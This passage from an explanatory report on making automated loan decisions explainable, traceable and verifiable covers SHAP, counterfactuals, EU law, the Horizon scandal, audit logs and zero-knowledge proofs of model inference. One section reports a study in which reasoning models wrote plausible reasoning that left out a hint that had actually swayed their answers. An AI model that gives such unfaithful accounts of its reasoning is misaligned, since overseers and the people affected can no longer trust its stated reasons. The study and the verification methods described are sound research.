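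The obvious method is to change one fact at a time. Low income alone raises the forecast from 6% to 9%, and a short history alone raises it to 8%. Those increases add up to five points, but the two facts together raise the forecast by six. The extra point comes from the combination, and it is not clear which fact it should be attributed to.

The economist Lloyd Shapley solved an equivalent problem in 1953, when he asked how the members of a group should share what they had earned together. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each contributes on joining, and averages over every possible order. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning under the name SHAP. With two factors there are two orders:

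| Order | Low income adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 3 points (6% to 9%) | 3 points (9% to 12%) |
| History first | 4 points (8% to 12%) | 2 points (6% to 8%) |
| **Average** | **3.5 points** | **2.5 points** |

The two averages add up to six, and each factor has received half of the extra point. For any number of factors *n*, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

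*S* is a set of factors that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of factors in it. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. The forecast *v*(*S*) uses the applicant's real values for the factors in *S* and typical values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the forecast once the factors in *S* are in place. For income, the empty set and the set containing only history each have a weight of one half, so the value is ½ × (9 − 6) + ½ × (12 − 8) = 3.5.

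Shapley proved that only this method meets a short list of reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that a factor that never changes the result gets no share. But the shares also depend on choices that the formula leaves open. If the bank compares our applicant with other people on low incomes, the starting point is 9%, and the short history accounts for all three remaining points. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who received only the second would not learn that income mattered.

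The calculation also requires forecasts for people who may not exist. To measure what a short credit history contributes on its own, the software must combine it with somebody else's income. That does no harm here, but a model that also uses age might have to produce a forecast for a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. The work also grows quickly with the number of factors. Twenty factors form about a million sets, so for many kinds of model the software estimates the values from a sample.

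People can also easily misread the values. An applicant who subtracts 2.5 from 12 would expect a forecast of 9.5% after building a typical credit history, but the model would give 9%. Shapley values divide up a forecast the model has already made, and they don't show what the forecast would be if one fact changed.

### What would have changed the result

For that, the bank can give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For our applicant, it could read: "With a typical credit history, your forecast would have been 9% and we would have approved the loan."

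Software finds such a statement by searching the versions of the application with a forecast of 10% or less for the one closest to the real application. It only has to run the model repeatedly, so the bank can keep the model's workings secret. The statement also depends on the bank's limit, whereas Shapley values do not. If the bank lowered its limit to 8.5%, the Shapley values would still be 3.5 and 2.5, but a longer history would no longer be enough.

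There is usually more than one counterfactual. With a typical income and a short credit history, the forecast would have been 8%, so the bank could also have told the applicant to earn more. To determine which change is "closest", somebody has to decide how many months of credit history the bank treats as equivalent to 100 euros of income. An applicant who could soon get a better-paid job would want to hear about income, while one on a fixed pension would rather hear about credit history.

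Following the advice may not work either. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan point out that a change to one fact can affect others. If our applicant changes jobs to earn more, a model that also counts time with the current employer may raise the forecast again. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant has a longer history.

A more serious weakness is that a true counterfactual can distract from an unfair rule. Suppose the model also adds points for living in a certain district. The sentence about credit history could still be accurate, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that their address affected the decision. A list of Shapley values would be more likely to reveal the effect of the address, if the bank showed the whole list.

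### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can read an application and explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to follow than a list of points. But the model generates those sentences in the same way as any other text, and they may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the result.

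One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had evidently influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models wrote a plausible argument for the answer without mentioning the hint.

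These were early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and newer ones may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reasoning models are considerably more faithful than non-reasoning models, though that study used only one kind of hint. The paper also points out that faithfulness varies with the task, so a good score on exam questions would not carry over to loan files.

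Part of the variation seems to depend on whether the model needs the written steps. To test this, researchers can insert an error into the reasoning and see whether it carries through to the rest of the text and the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the written reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and links the difference to task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes further evidence, including a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often went on writing long after they had settled on an answer, especially on easy questions. A short loan application is probably easy for a current model, so its stated reasons for refusing one deserve more suspicion than its written working on a difficult proof.

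*Position* (2026) describes a test that a bank could run on the loan refusal letters its model writes. If a letter gives a short credit history as the reason, the bank changes the history in the file and leaves everything else the same. If the model still refuses the loan, the stated reason was not decisive. The bank can also change something the letter did not mention, such as the applicant's first name, to see whether the result changes. Passing the test on a few thousand files shows that the model's stated reasons are usually faithful, but not that they are in every case.

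### What the applicant is entitled to know

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025).

A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the agency had reached its result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent CK a score indicating very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had to explain more, but the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the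 agency had already done enough.

CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the data behind the score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check the explanation against them. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

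The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. She needed to understand which of her data the agency had used, and how, to contest the decision effectively. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result.

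That is very close to a counterfactual explanation. On this reading, our bank could probably comply by saying that it refused the loan because of low income and a short credit history, and that a typical figure for either would have led to approval. Sending the Shapley formula would not be enough, though the values of 3.5 and 2.5 points, with a plain explanation, might help. The words "actually applied" matter most where a language model writes the letter. Fluent reasons that had no influence on the result would presumably not meet that requirement.

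Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a business secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The applicant may therefore never see the model's weights, but an official can, and may be able to check whether the explanation is true.

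If the clerk really considers the application, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the bank can argue that this part of Article 15 does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap by covering decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring, even if a person made the final decision. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation could therefore include the clerk's own reasons. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

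Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers such as the bank to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A credit-risk manager could learn from them that forecasts are unreliable for recent arrivals in the country. Until the rules for high-risk credit scoring apply in December 2027, applicants will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

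### Whether explanations help the reviewer

An explanation that lets an applicant contest a refusal may not help a clerk notice a mistake. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes, and the results are mostly disappointing.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People were more likely to accept the AI's suggestions when these came with explanations, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. The explanations did not make people more accurate than showing them how confident the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis also found no reliable evidence that explanations help people and AI perform better together.

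The same problem appeared among expert clinicians. In an experiment published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of patients' acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Working alone, they were right 73% of the time. Some then saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray the model had used, which could have shown them that it was using the wrong parts. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

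Readable models did not solve the problem either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, also from 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see exactly how the model calculated a price from a few facts, such as the number of bathrooms. They were better at predicting the model's estimates than participants who saw only its answers, but worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them. This counts against the hope that reviewers will catch more errors if they can read the model, though Rudin's other arguments do not depend on that hope.

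Explanations have worked better when they made the answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's suggestions. They report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that explanations reduced blind agreement when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much quicker. When checking still took a lot of work, people often agreed with the AI without checking.

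The clerk's case is more like the laborious mazes. "Income 3.5 points, history 2.5" explains where the 12% came from, but the clerk can't tell from it whether the 12% is right. "Low income: 1,400 euros, from the March payslip" would be more useful, because the clerk could open the payslip and see that it predates a pay rise. The clerk would still have to check, and a cited source can make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations apparently did.

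### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could extend the bank trial from the previous section to test explanations. Clerks with equal time and authority would review files showing either the forecast alone or the forecast with Shapley values, a counterfactual, or a link to the evidence behind each fact. The researchers would then compare how often each group overturned wrong results and how often it overturned right ones.

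To tell whether an explanation raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 errors in each group. At an error rate of 5%, that means about 7,800 files per group. Planting errors would greatly reduce the number of files needed, but planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones.

Explanations given to applicants need a different test. After reading the bank's explanation, applicants could be shown a few altered versions of their application and asked which ones the bank would approve. If they did no better than people who had received a refusal without an explanation, the explanation would have failed, even if it satisfied the lawyers. Investigators could also, with the applicants' consent, put the same mistakes into the files of both groups and count how many people in each group found them and got them corrected.

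## Can a decision be reconstructed from its records?

Suppose our applicant takes the bank to court a year after the refusal. By then the bank has replaced its model and the clerk has left. The applicant says the income figure came from a March payslip, issued before a pay rise, and that the forecast would have been 8% with the right figure.

The bank runs the old file through its new model and gets 9%. That is below the limit, but it is no evidence of what happened last year. To reconstruct the refusal, the bank needs these records:

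| Record | In this case | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Income of 1,400 euros, from the March payslip; credit history from an agency | Whether a figure was wrong or out of date, and who supplied it |
| Model version | The trained model in use that day | What the forecast would have been with the right income |
| Threshold | 10%, and who set it and when | Whether the refusal followed the bank's own rule |
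| Output | 12% | Whether the applicant was really above the limit |
| What the clerk saw | The 12%, the limit and a "confirm" button, but no payslip | Whether the clerk could have noticed the mistake |
| Time spent | 28 seconds | Whether there was time to check anything |
| What the clerk did, and why | Confirmed, "above limit" | Who refused the loan, and whether they considered anything besides the score |
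| What the bank told the applicant | The letter and its date | Whether the stated reasons match the recorded ones |

The saved output proves that the forecast was 12%, but showing that the correct income would have lowered it to 8% requires the old model. A bank that kept everything except the model could confirm the payslip mistake and still deny that it made any difference.

### Models that change, vary or belong to someone else

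The bank has to store the old trained model itself, because it could not recreate the model from the training program alone. As Hauer and colleagues explain, the result also depends on settings that are usually not in the code, on the rule for when training stops and, for some methods, on the order of the training data. Storing the model is easy if the bank updates it once a year. If the model adjusts itself after every loan, the bank needs a copy from the time of each decision or a record of every adjustment.

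A language model can also give different answers to the same file, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, small rounding differences can change an answer. Running the model again therefore can't prove what it originally produced. But repeated runs can show that a decision depended partly on chance, for example if the model refuses the same applicant in only 60 of 100 runs.

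When the model runs on a supplier's computers, the bank may know it only by name. Suppliers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and they withdraw old versions. The bank would need to record the exact version and have a contract requiring the supplier to keep that version, or run it on request, for as long as applicants can sue.

### What AI agents leave behind

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software. To process a loan application, it might fetch the credit history, read the payslip, look up the employer online, have a second agent calculate what the applicant can afford, and send the decision letter. If the second agent mistook a monthly income for a yearly one, the applicant could be wrongly refused in a letter that looks like any other refusal. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs a record of each step, including what each tool returned. The record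 should hold a copy of the employer's web page rather than just a link, because the page may have changed since the decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the recommendation, decision, action and effect, with one entry for every handoff between agents. It separates the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. For example, an agent may decide to send a letter but fail to send it.

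Common practice is less thorough. Developers usually monitor agents with traces, which list the calls to models and tools in order. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets widely used formats for monitoring software, has conventions for recording details such as the model's name, the tool, the time taken and any error. Recording the model's input and output text is optional and off by default, because it may contain sensitive data. With those defaults, a bank could prove that its agent contacted the credit agency at 10:41, but not what the agency replied. Few companies publish what their agents record, so it is unclear how many record more than the defaults.

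Agents also often work through an employee's account, so the bank's other systems record their actions as the employee's. The bank can avoid this by giving each agent its own account and recording who started it.

### Six months of logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Like the other high-risk rules, it will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use.

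The European Commission's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require a credit model's log to include the forecast, the limit or the clerk's name. A log that meets the article's three purposes might contain enough to detect that refusals have doubled, but not enough to reconstruct any one refusal.

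Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if other laws require it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty. If a supplier runs the model and the bank runs the clerk's screen, each will have part of the record, and a court will have to match the two parts.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. A company that keeps them for only six months will have deleted them before our applicant sues. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets a separate rule for banks, which must keep the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. How long our applicant's log is kept therefore depends largely on that law.

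### Standards still in draft

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June. Neither was finished at that point, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

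*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises earlier international and European drafts. Under the international draft, a system would log its routine operation, automated checks and interventions by people. The entries would include times, components, errors and how the system handled them, and, where privacy permits, user identities. There is no fixed format, and under the European draft providers would use risk management to work out which events to log.

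Such a log would mainly record how the software behaved. An override is clearly an intervention, but a clerk's click on "confirm" may not count as one. VDE's list includes neither the clerk's reasons nor the time spent. The European draft has a section on the people who review a result, but only for biometric identification.

The final steps could be quick because CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that their AI standards can skip the formal vote if the comment round goes well. They would then address the comments in the next version. The European Commission then checks whether a standard reflects the law. If it does, and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

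### The applicant's privacy and the clerk's

Under the GDPR, organisations may hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A complete record of every loan decision contains the payslips and debts of everyone who applied, including the many who will never complain, and anyone who stole the record would have all of this data.

The bank can reduce the risk by storing names separately from files, limiting who can match the two, and deleting the documents once the deadline for legal claims has passed. Deleting them earlier would protect most applicants but harm the few who go on to sue. The GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that someone needs for a legal claim, but when the bank refuses an application, nobody knows whether its file will be needed for one.

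The log also records the clerk's actions to the second. A manager could use it to rank clerks by speed, which would give them a reason to confirm without reading. Asking for a written reason only when clerks override the system also encourages this, because one click is easier than writing a paragraph. The bank could ask for a short reason whether they confirm or override, though clerks may soon paste in the same one every time.

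If the bank used AI to evaluate clerks from these logs, that system would itself be high-risk under the AI Act. Article 26(7) would require the bank to inform the clerks and their representatives before using it.

Applicants may want to know who handled their file. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar request from a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why his data had been viewed. He could have the employees' names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account. On that reasoning, our applicant could perhaps learn that someone spent 28 seconds on the file, but not who it was.

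### The Post Office and Horizon

The best-known failure of traceability involved Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The UK's Post Office used it to keep the accounts of branches run by subpostmasters, most of them self-employed. Horizon calculated how much money a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible.

From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people for theft and fraud using these shortfalls as evidence, according to *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable*. Courts sent some to prison and fined others. The BBC reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were wrongly accused. People made every decision to prosecute, but they relied on Horizon's figures.

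No one could tell from those figures whether money was missing or the software had made an error. In *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser concluded in December 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had made it. The Post Office had long denied that such remote access was possible.

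Fujitsu held better evidence, including a log of known errors and detailed audit data, but subpostmasters had no access to either, and the prosecution often failed to obtain or disclose them. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose its problems. A public inquiry found in July 2025 that the Post Office's leaders ought to have realised that Horizon had faults, yet "maintained the fiction" that its figures were always right (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Police are waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report before they recommend any charges. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the report will be published in September 2026 at the earliest.

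### The presumption that computers work

The law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, found it impractical for complex systems. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

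According to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut that presumption, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the record is reliable. But the defendant has to find that evidence first. A barrister quoted by Computer Weekly explained that subpostmasters could only point to the shortfalls, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the information about faults.

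In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing the rule. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, then tried to change it by amending the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. One version of her amendment would simply have reinstated Section 69. In February 2026 a minister said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

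A later version of the amendment proposed legislation and court rules for testing and challenging computer evidence. The House of Lords debated it on 10 March 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In that debate, Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the "absurdity" of the presumption, which was still in force, would remain. He also asked whether any new rules would cover civil as well as criminal courts.

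Reversing the presumption that computer evidence is reliable would also cause problems, since prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every email and breathalyser reading. A narrower rule could require an organisation to disclose its system's known faults and who can alter the data whenever that system produced the main evidence against someone.

The presumption also applies in civil cases. If our applicant sued in England and the bank's log recorded a twenty-minute review, the court would accept that figure unless the applicant gave it reason to doubt it. A log that shows every later change would make such records more trustworthy. It would have exposed the transactions that Fujitsu inserted, but not the errors in Horizon's own calculations.

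### Whether the person had a choice

Even an accurate log can mislead people about responsibility. The entry "Confirmed, 28 seconds, above limit" looks the same whether the clerk agreed with the refusal or was forbidden to approve anyone above 10%. To find out which, a court would have to examine the clerk's written authority and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It asks for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

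The subpostmasters' own entries in Horizon had the same defect. They had to balance their accounts at the end of each period to continue trading. If there was a shortfall, they could pay it at once or agree to settle it with the Post Office later, but Horizon had no button for disputing it. A subpostmaster who was sure the figure was wrong left the same entry as one who accepted it, and the Post Office treated both as having admitted the debt.

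## Can outsiders check a decision without trusting the operator?

The subpostmasters could not check Horizon because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. The bank in the loan example also keeps its own log, runs its own model and reports its own accuracy. The applicant's lawyer or a regulator might want to check three claims:

- **The records are unaltered.** The log is the same today as on the day of the refusal.
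- **The bank applied its declared rule.** The declared model and the 10% limit really produced this refusal.
- **The system performs as claimed.** For example, about 12% of people with a 12% forecast default.

Each claim needs a different method, and a bank can pass one check while failing the others.

### Chaining the log

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Part of the bank's log might look like this, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones often have 64):

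| Entry | Content | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | 8%, approved | 5d20 | a3f9 |
| 312 | 12%, refused after 28 seconds | a3f9 | 71bc |
| 313 | 6%, approved | 71bc | e804 |

Suppose someone at the bank later changes "28 seconds" to "20 minutes". Entry 312 then has a new fingerprint, but entry 313 still contains the old one, 71bc. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the fingerprints of entry 312 and every later entry. A computer can do that quickly, so the chain protects the log only if somebody outside the bank holds a recent fingerprint. The bank could send the latest one to its regulator every evening, so that the regulator could detect later changes to anything recorded up to then. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a related system for governments, in which nobody can back-date a record and the public can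 verify audits even though the records and the rules stay secret.

The applicant's lawyer can check one entry without seeing anyone else's file. The bank combines the day's fingerprints in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left, which it publishes. For 400 refusals, nine extra fingerprints are enough to show that the applicant's entry is included in the published one.

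A chain protects false entries as well as true ones, so if the software originally recorded a false "20 minutes", the chain will preserve it. The chain also doesn't prove who made an entry. Fujitsu staff could have added a new transaction in a subpostmaster's name without breaking a chain. To prevent this, each branch would have to sign its entries with a digital key that Fujitsu did not have.

### Sealing the rule in advance

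The bank imagined at the start could have kept a perfect hash chain while publishing a limit of 15% and using 10%. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem. Even if an organisation publishes everything about a rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their case. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they announced a set of rules beforehand and applied it consistently. They also want this to work when the rule is secret, because a tax authority that published its warning signs, for example, would show tax cheats how to avoid an audit.

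Their scheme uses cryptographic commitments, which they compare to sealed envelopes. The bank combines its rule (the trained model and the limit) with a long random number and publishes a fingerprint of the result. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the bank cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. Without the random number, someone who already knew the model could try every limit from 1% to 100% and see which one gave the published fingerprint.

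For the loan, the scheme would work like this:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes a commitment to its rule, called A.
2. When it decides our applicant's case, it publishes a commitment to the data in the file, B, and another to the outcome, C.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the outcome in C.
4. The applicant's lawyer runs a public program to check the proof, and confirms that other applicants' decisions refer to the same A.
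5. If the applicant sues, a court can order the bank to reveal the rule, the data and the random numbers, and check that they match the commitments.

A bank that had committed to a limit of 15% could not complete step 3 for an applicant it refused at 12%. The bank could still refuse to open its commitments in step 5, or they could turn out to contain something meaningless. Everybody would know that the bank had misbehaved, but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the missing contents, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence.

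The bank has to publish A early because it could otherwise write a rule to fit a particular person. An early commitment also lets a regulator test the software and verify later that the bank used the version tested. US elections have lacked such a check. Many jurisdictions require certified voting software, but officials have often used updated versions that nobody had certified.

### Proving something without revealing it

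An example with two balls shows how a zero-knowledge proof works. Anna is colour-blind, and the balls look identical to her. Ben says that one is red and the other green. Anna hides them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, Ben can always tell. If he is lying, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Anna is convinced that the colours differ, but she still does not know which ball is red.

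To prove a loan decision, the bank's software breaks the calculation into small arithmetic steps and commits to the results. It encodes them so that a single false step would change much of the encoded version. It then has to answer random questions about that version, and a bank that had cheated would almost certainly get some wrong. The software derives the questions from the commitments, so nobody has to ask them in person and the bank can't predict them before it has committed. The software also adds random numbers to hide the model and the applicant's data.

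Kroll and colleagues point out that such proofs can also show that the rule has certain properties, for instance that reversing the applicant's gender would not have changed a credit score. A model could pass that test and still disadvantage women through facts correlated with gender, such as part-time work.

Rules that involve chance need an extra precaution. Suppose a language model refuses a certain applicant in 60 of 100 runs. A bank that wanted to refuse this person could run the model up to five times, with a 99% chance of getting at least one refusal, and then prove that this refusal followed the rule. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose calculating all random choices from one starting number, the seed. The seed would combine a number that the applicant writes on the form with one that the bank had already committed to, so that neither the applicant nor the bank could control it.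 They apply their methods to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 residence visas a year partly at random.

### What a proof costs

An ordinary credit model may need only a few dozen multiplications per applicant, so proving its result should take little computation. Proofs are much harder for language models, which do billions of multiplications for every token (a word or part of a word). There is also more reason to check language models, because a bank that rents one from a supplier cannot see what it is getting. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, warn that suppliers may secretly use a smaller model to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that an attacker could tamper with the response on its way to the user.

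The models that such systems can handle grew enormously between 2025 and late 2026. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives these figures for zkGPT, for Anthropic's FlashProve and for Sable itself:

| System | Model | Speed of proving | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, an early and very small language model | About 22 seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one graphics processor | No |
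| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one graphics processor | Yes |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 US cents for a 4,096-token request. If the bank used a language model on files of that length, proofs for 400 refusals a day would cost about $26, far less than one clerk's daily wages.

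The bank might still be unable to use Sable, because each proof reveals a little about the model. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could work out all the model's parameters. At 400 proofs a day, that would take 48 days, so Sable suits models that are already public. Sable also proves the output of a converted model, which calculates only in whole numbers to avoid rounding differences between runs. The converted Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original about 86% of the time, so the bank would have to use the converted model for its decisions and test that model's accuracy.

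FlashProve keeps the model hidden, but an answer with a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as one without, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg reports that each proof covers a single token by default. That could be enough for an answer of "approve" or "refuse", but not for a full refusal letter.

Checking random samples of a calculation takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one full calculation by a model with 7 billion parameters. Committing to a record of the calculation, so that a checker could open random parts of it, took 5.8 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on models of up to 70 billion parameters, with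 only one run of the largest.

Checking a random sample of steps can miss small changes. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one step in a million is false, they will almost certainly find nothing. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a supplier that substituted a cheaper model, since that changes nearly every step, but poor at exposing someone who ran the right model and then changed "approve" to "refuse". *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists small changes to the output among the things that its sampled proofs do not protect against.

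Many lenders may not need zero-knowledge proofs. A bank could publish its commitments, and an inspector from the regulator, sworn to secrecy, could open a few hundred at random and rerun the model. The public would have to trust the inspector, but not the bank. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful where even an inspector should not see the data, or where people distrust the inspector too. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies these proofs to secret court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to what they did, prove that their conduct was consistent, and jointly calculate statistics without revealing individual cases.

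### Whether 10% means 10%

Proof that the bank used its model doesn't show that the model forecasts well. Someone has to check that by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Suppose the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, and 140 defaulted. The bank should have expected about 100 defaults, so the forecast was too low. If borrowers default independently, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. But a recession can make many people default at once, so an auditor would want several years of figures.

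A calibrated model can still be useless. If 14% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a forecast of 14% is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good borrower from a bad one. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

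*N* is the number of loans, *f* is the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. With a forecast of 10%, each of the 140 defaulters contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and each of the 860 others contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, which averages 0.122. Other forecasts for the same 1,000 people would have scored as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score |
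|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.1220 |
| 14% for everyone | 0.1204 |
| 4% for 500 people, of whom 20 default, and 24% for the other 500, of whom 120 default | 0.1104 |

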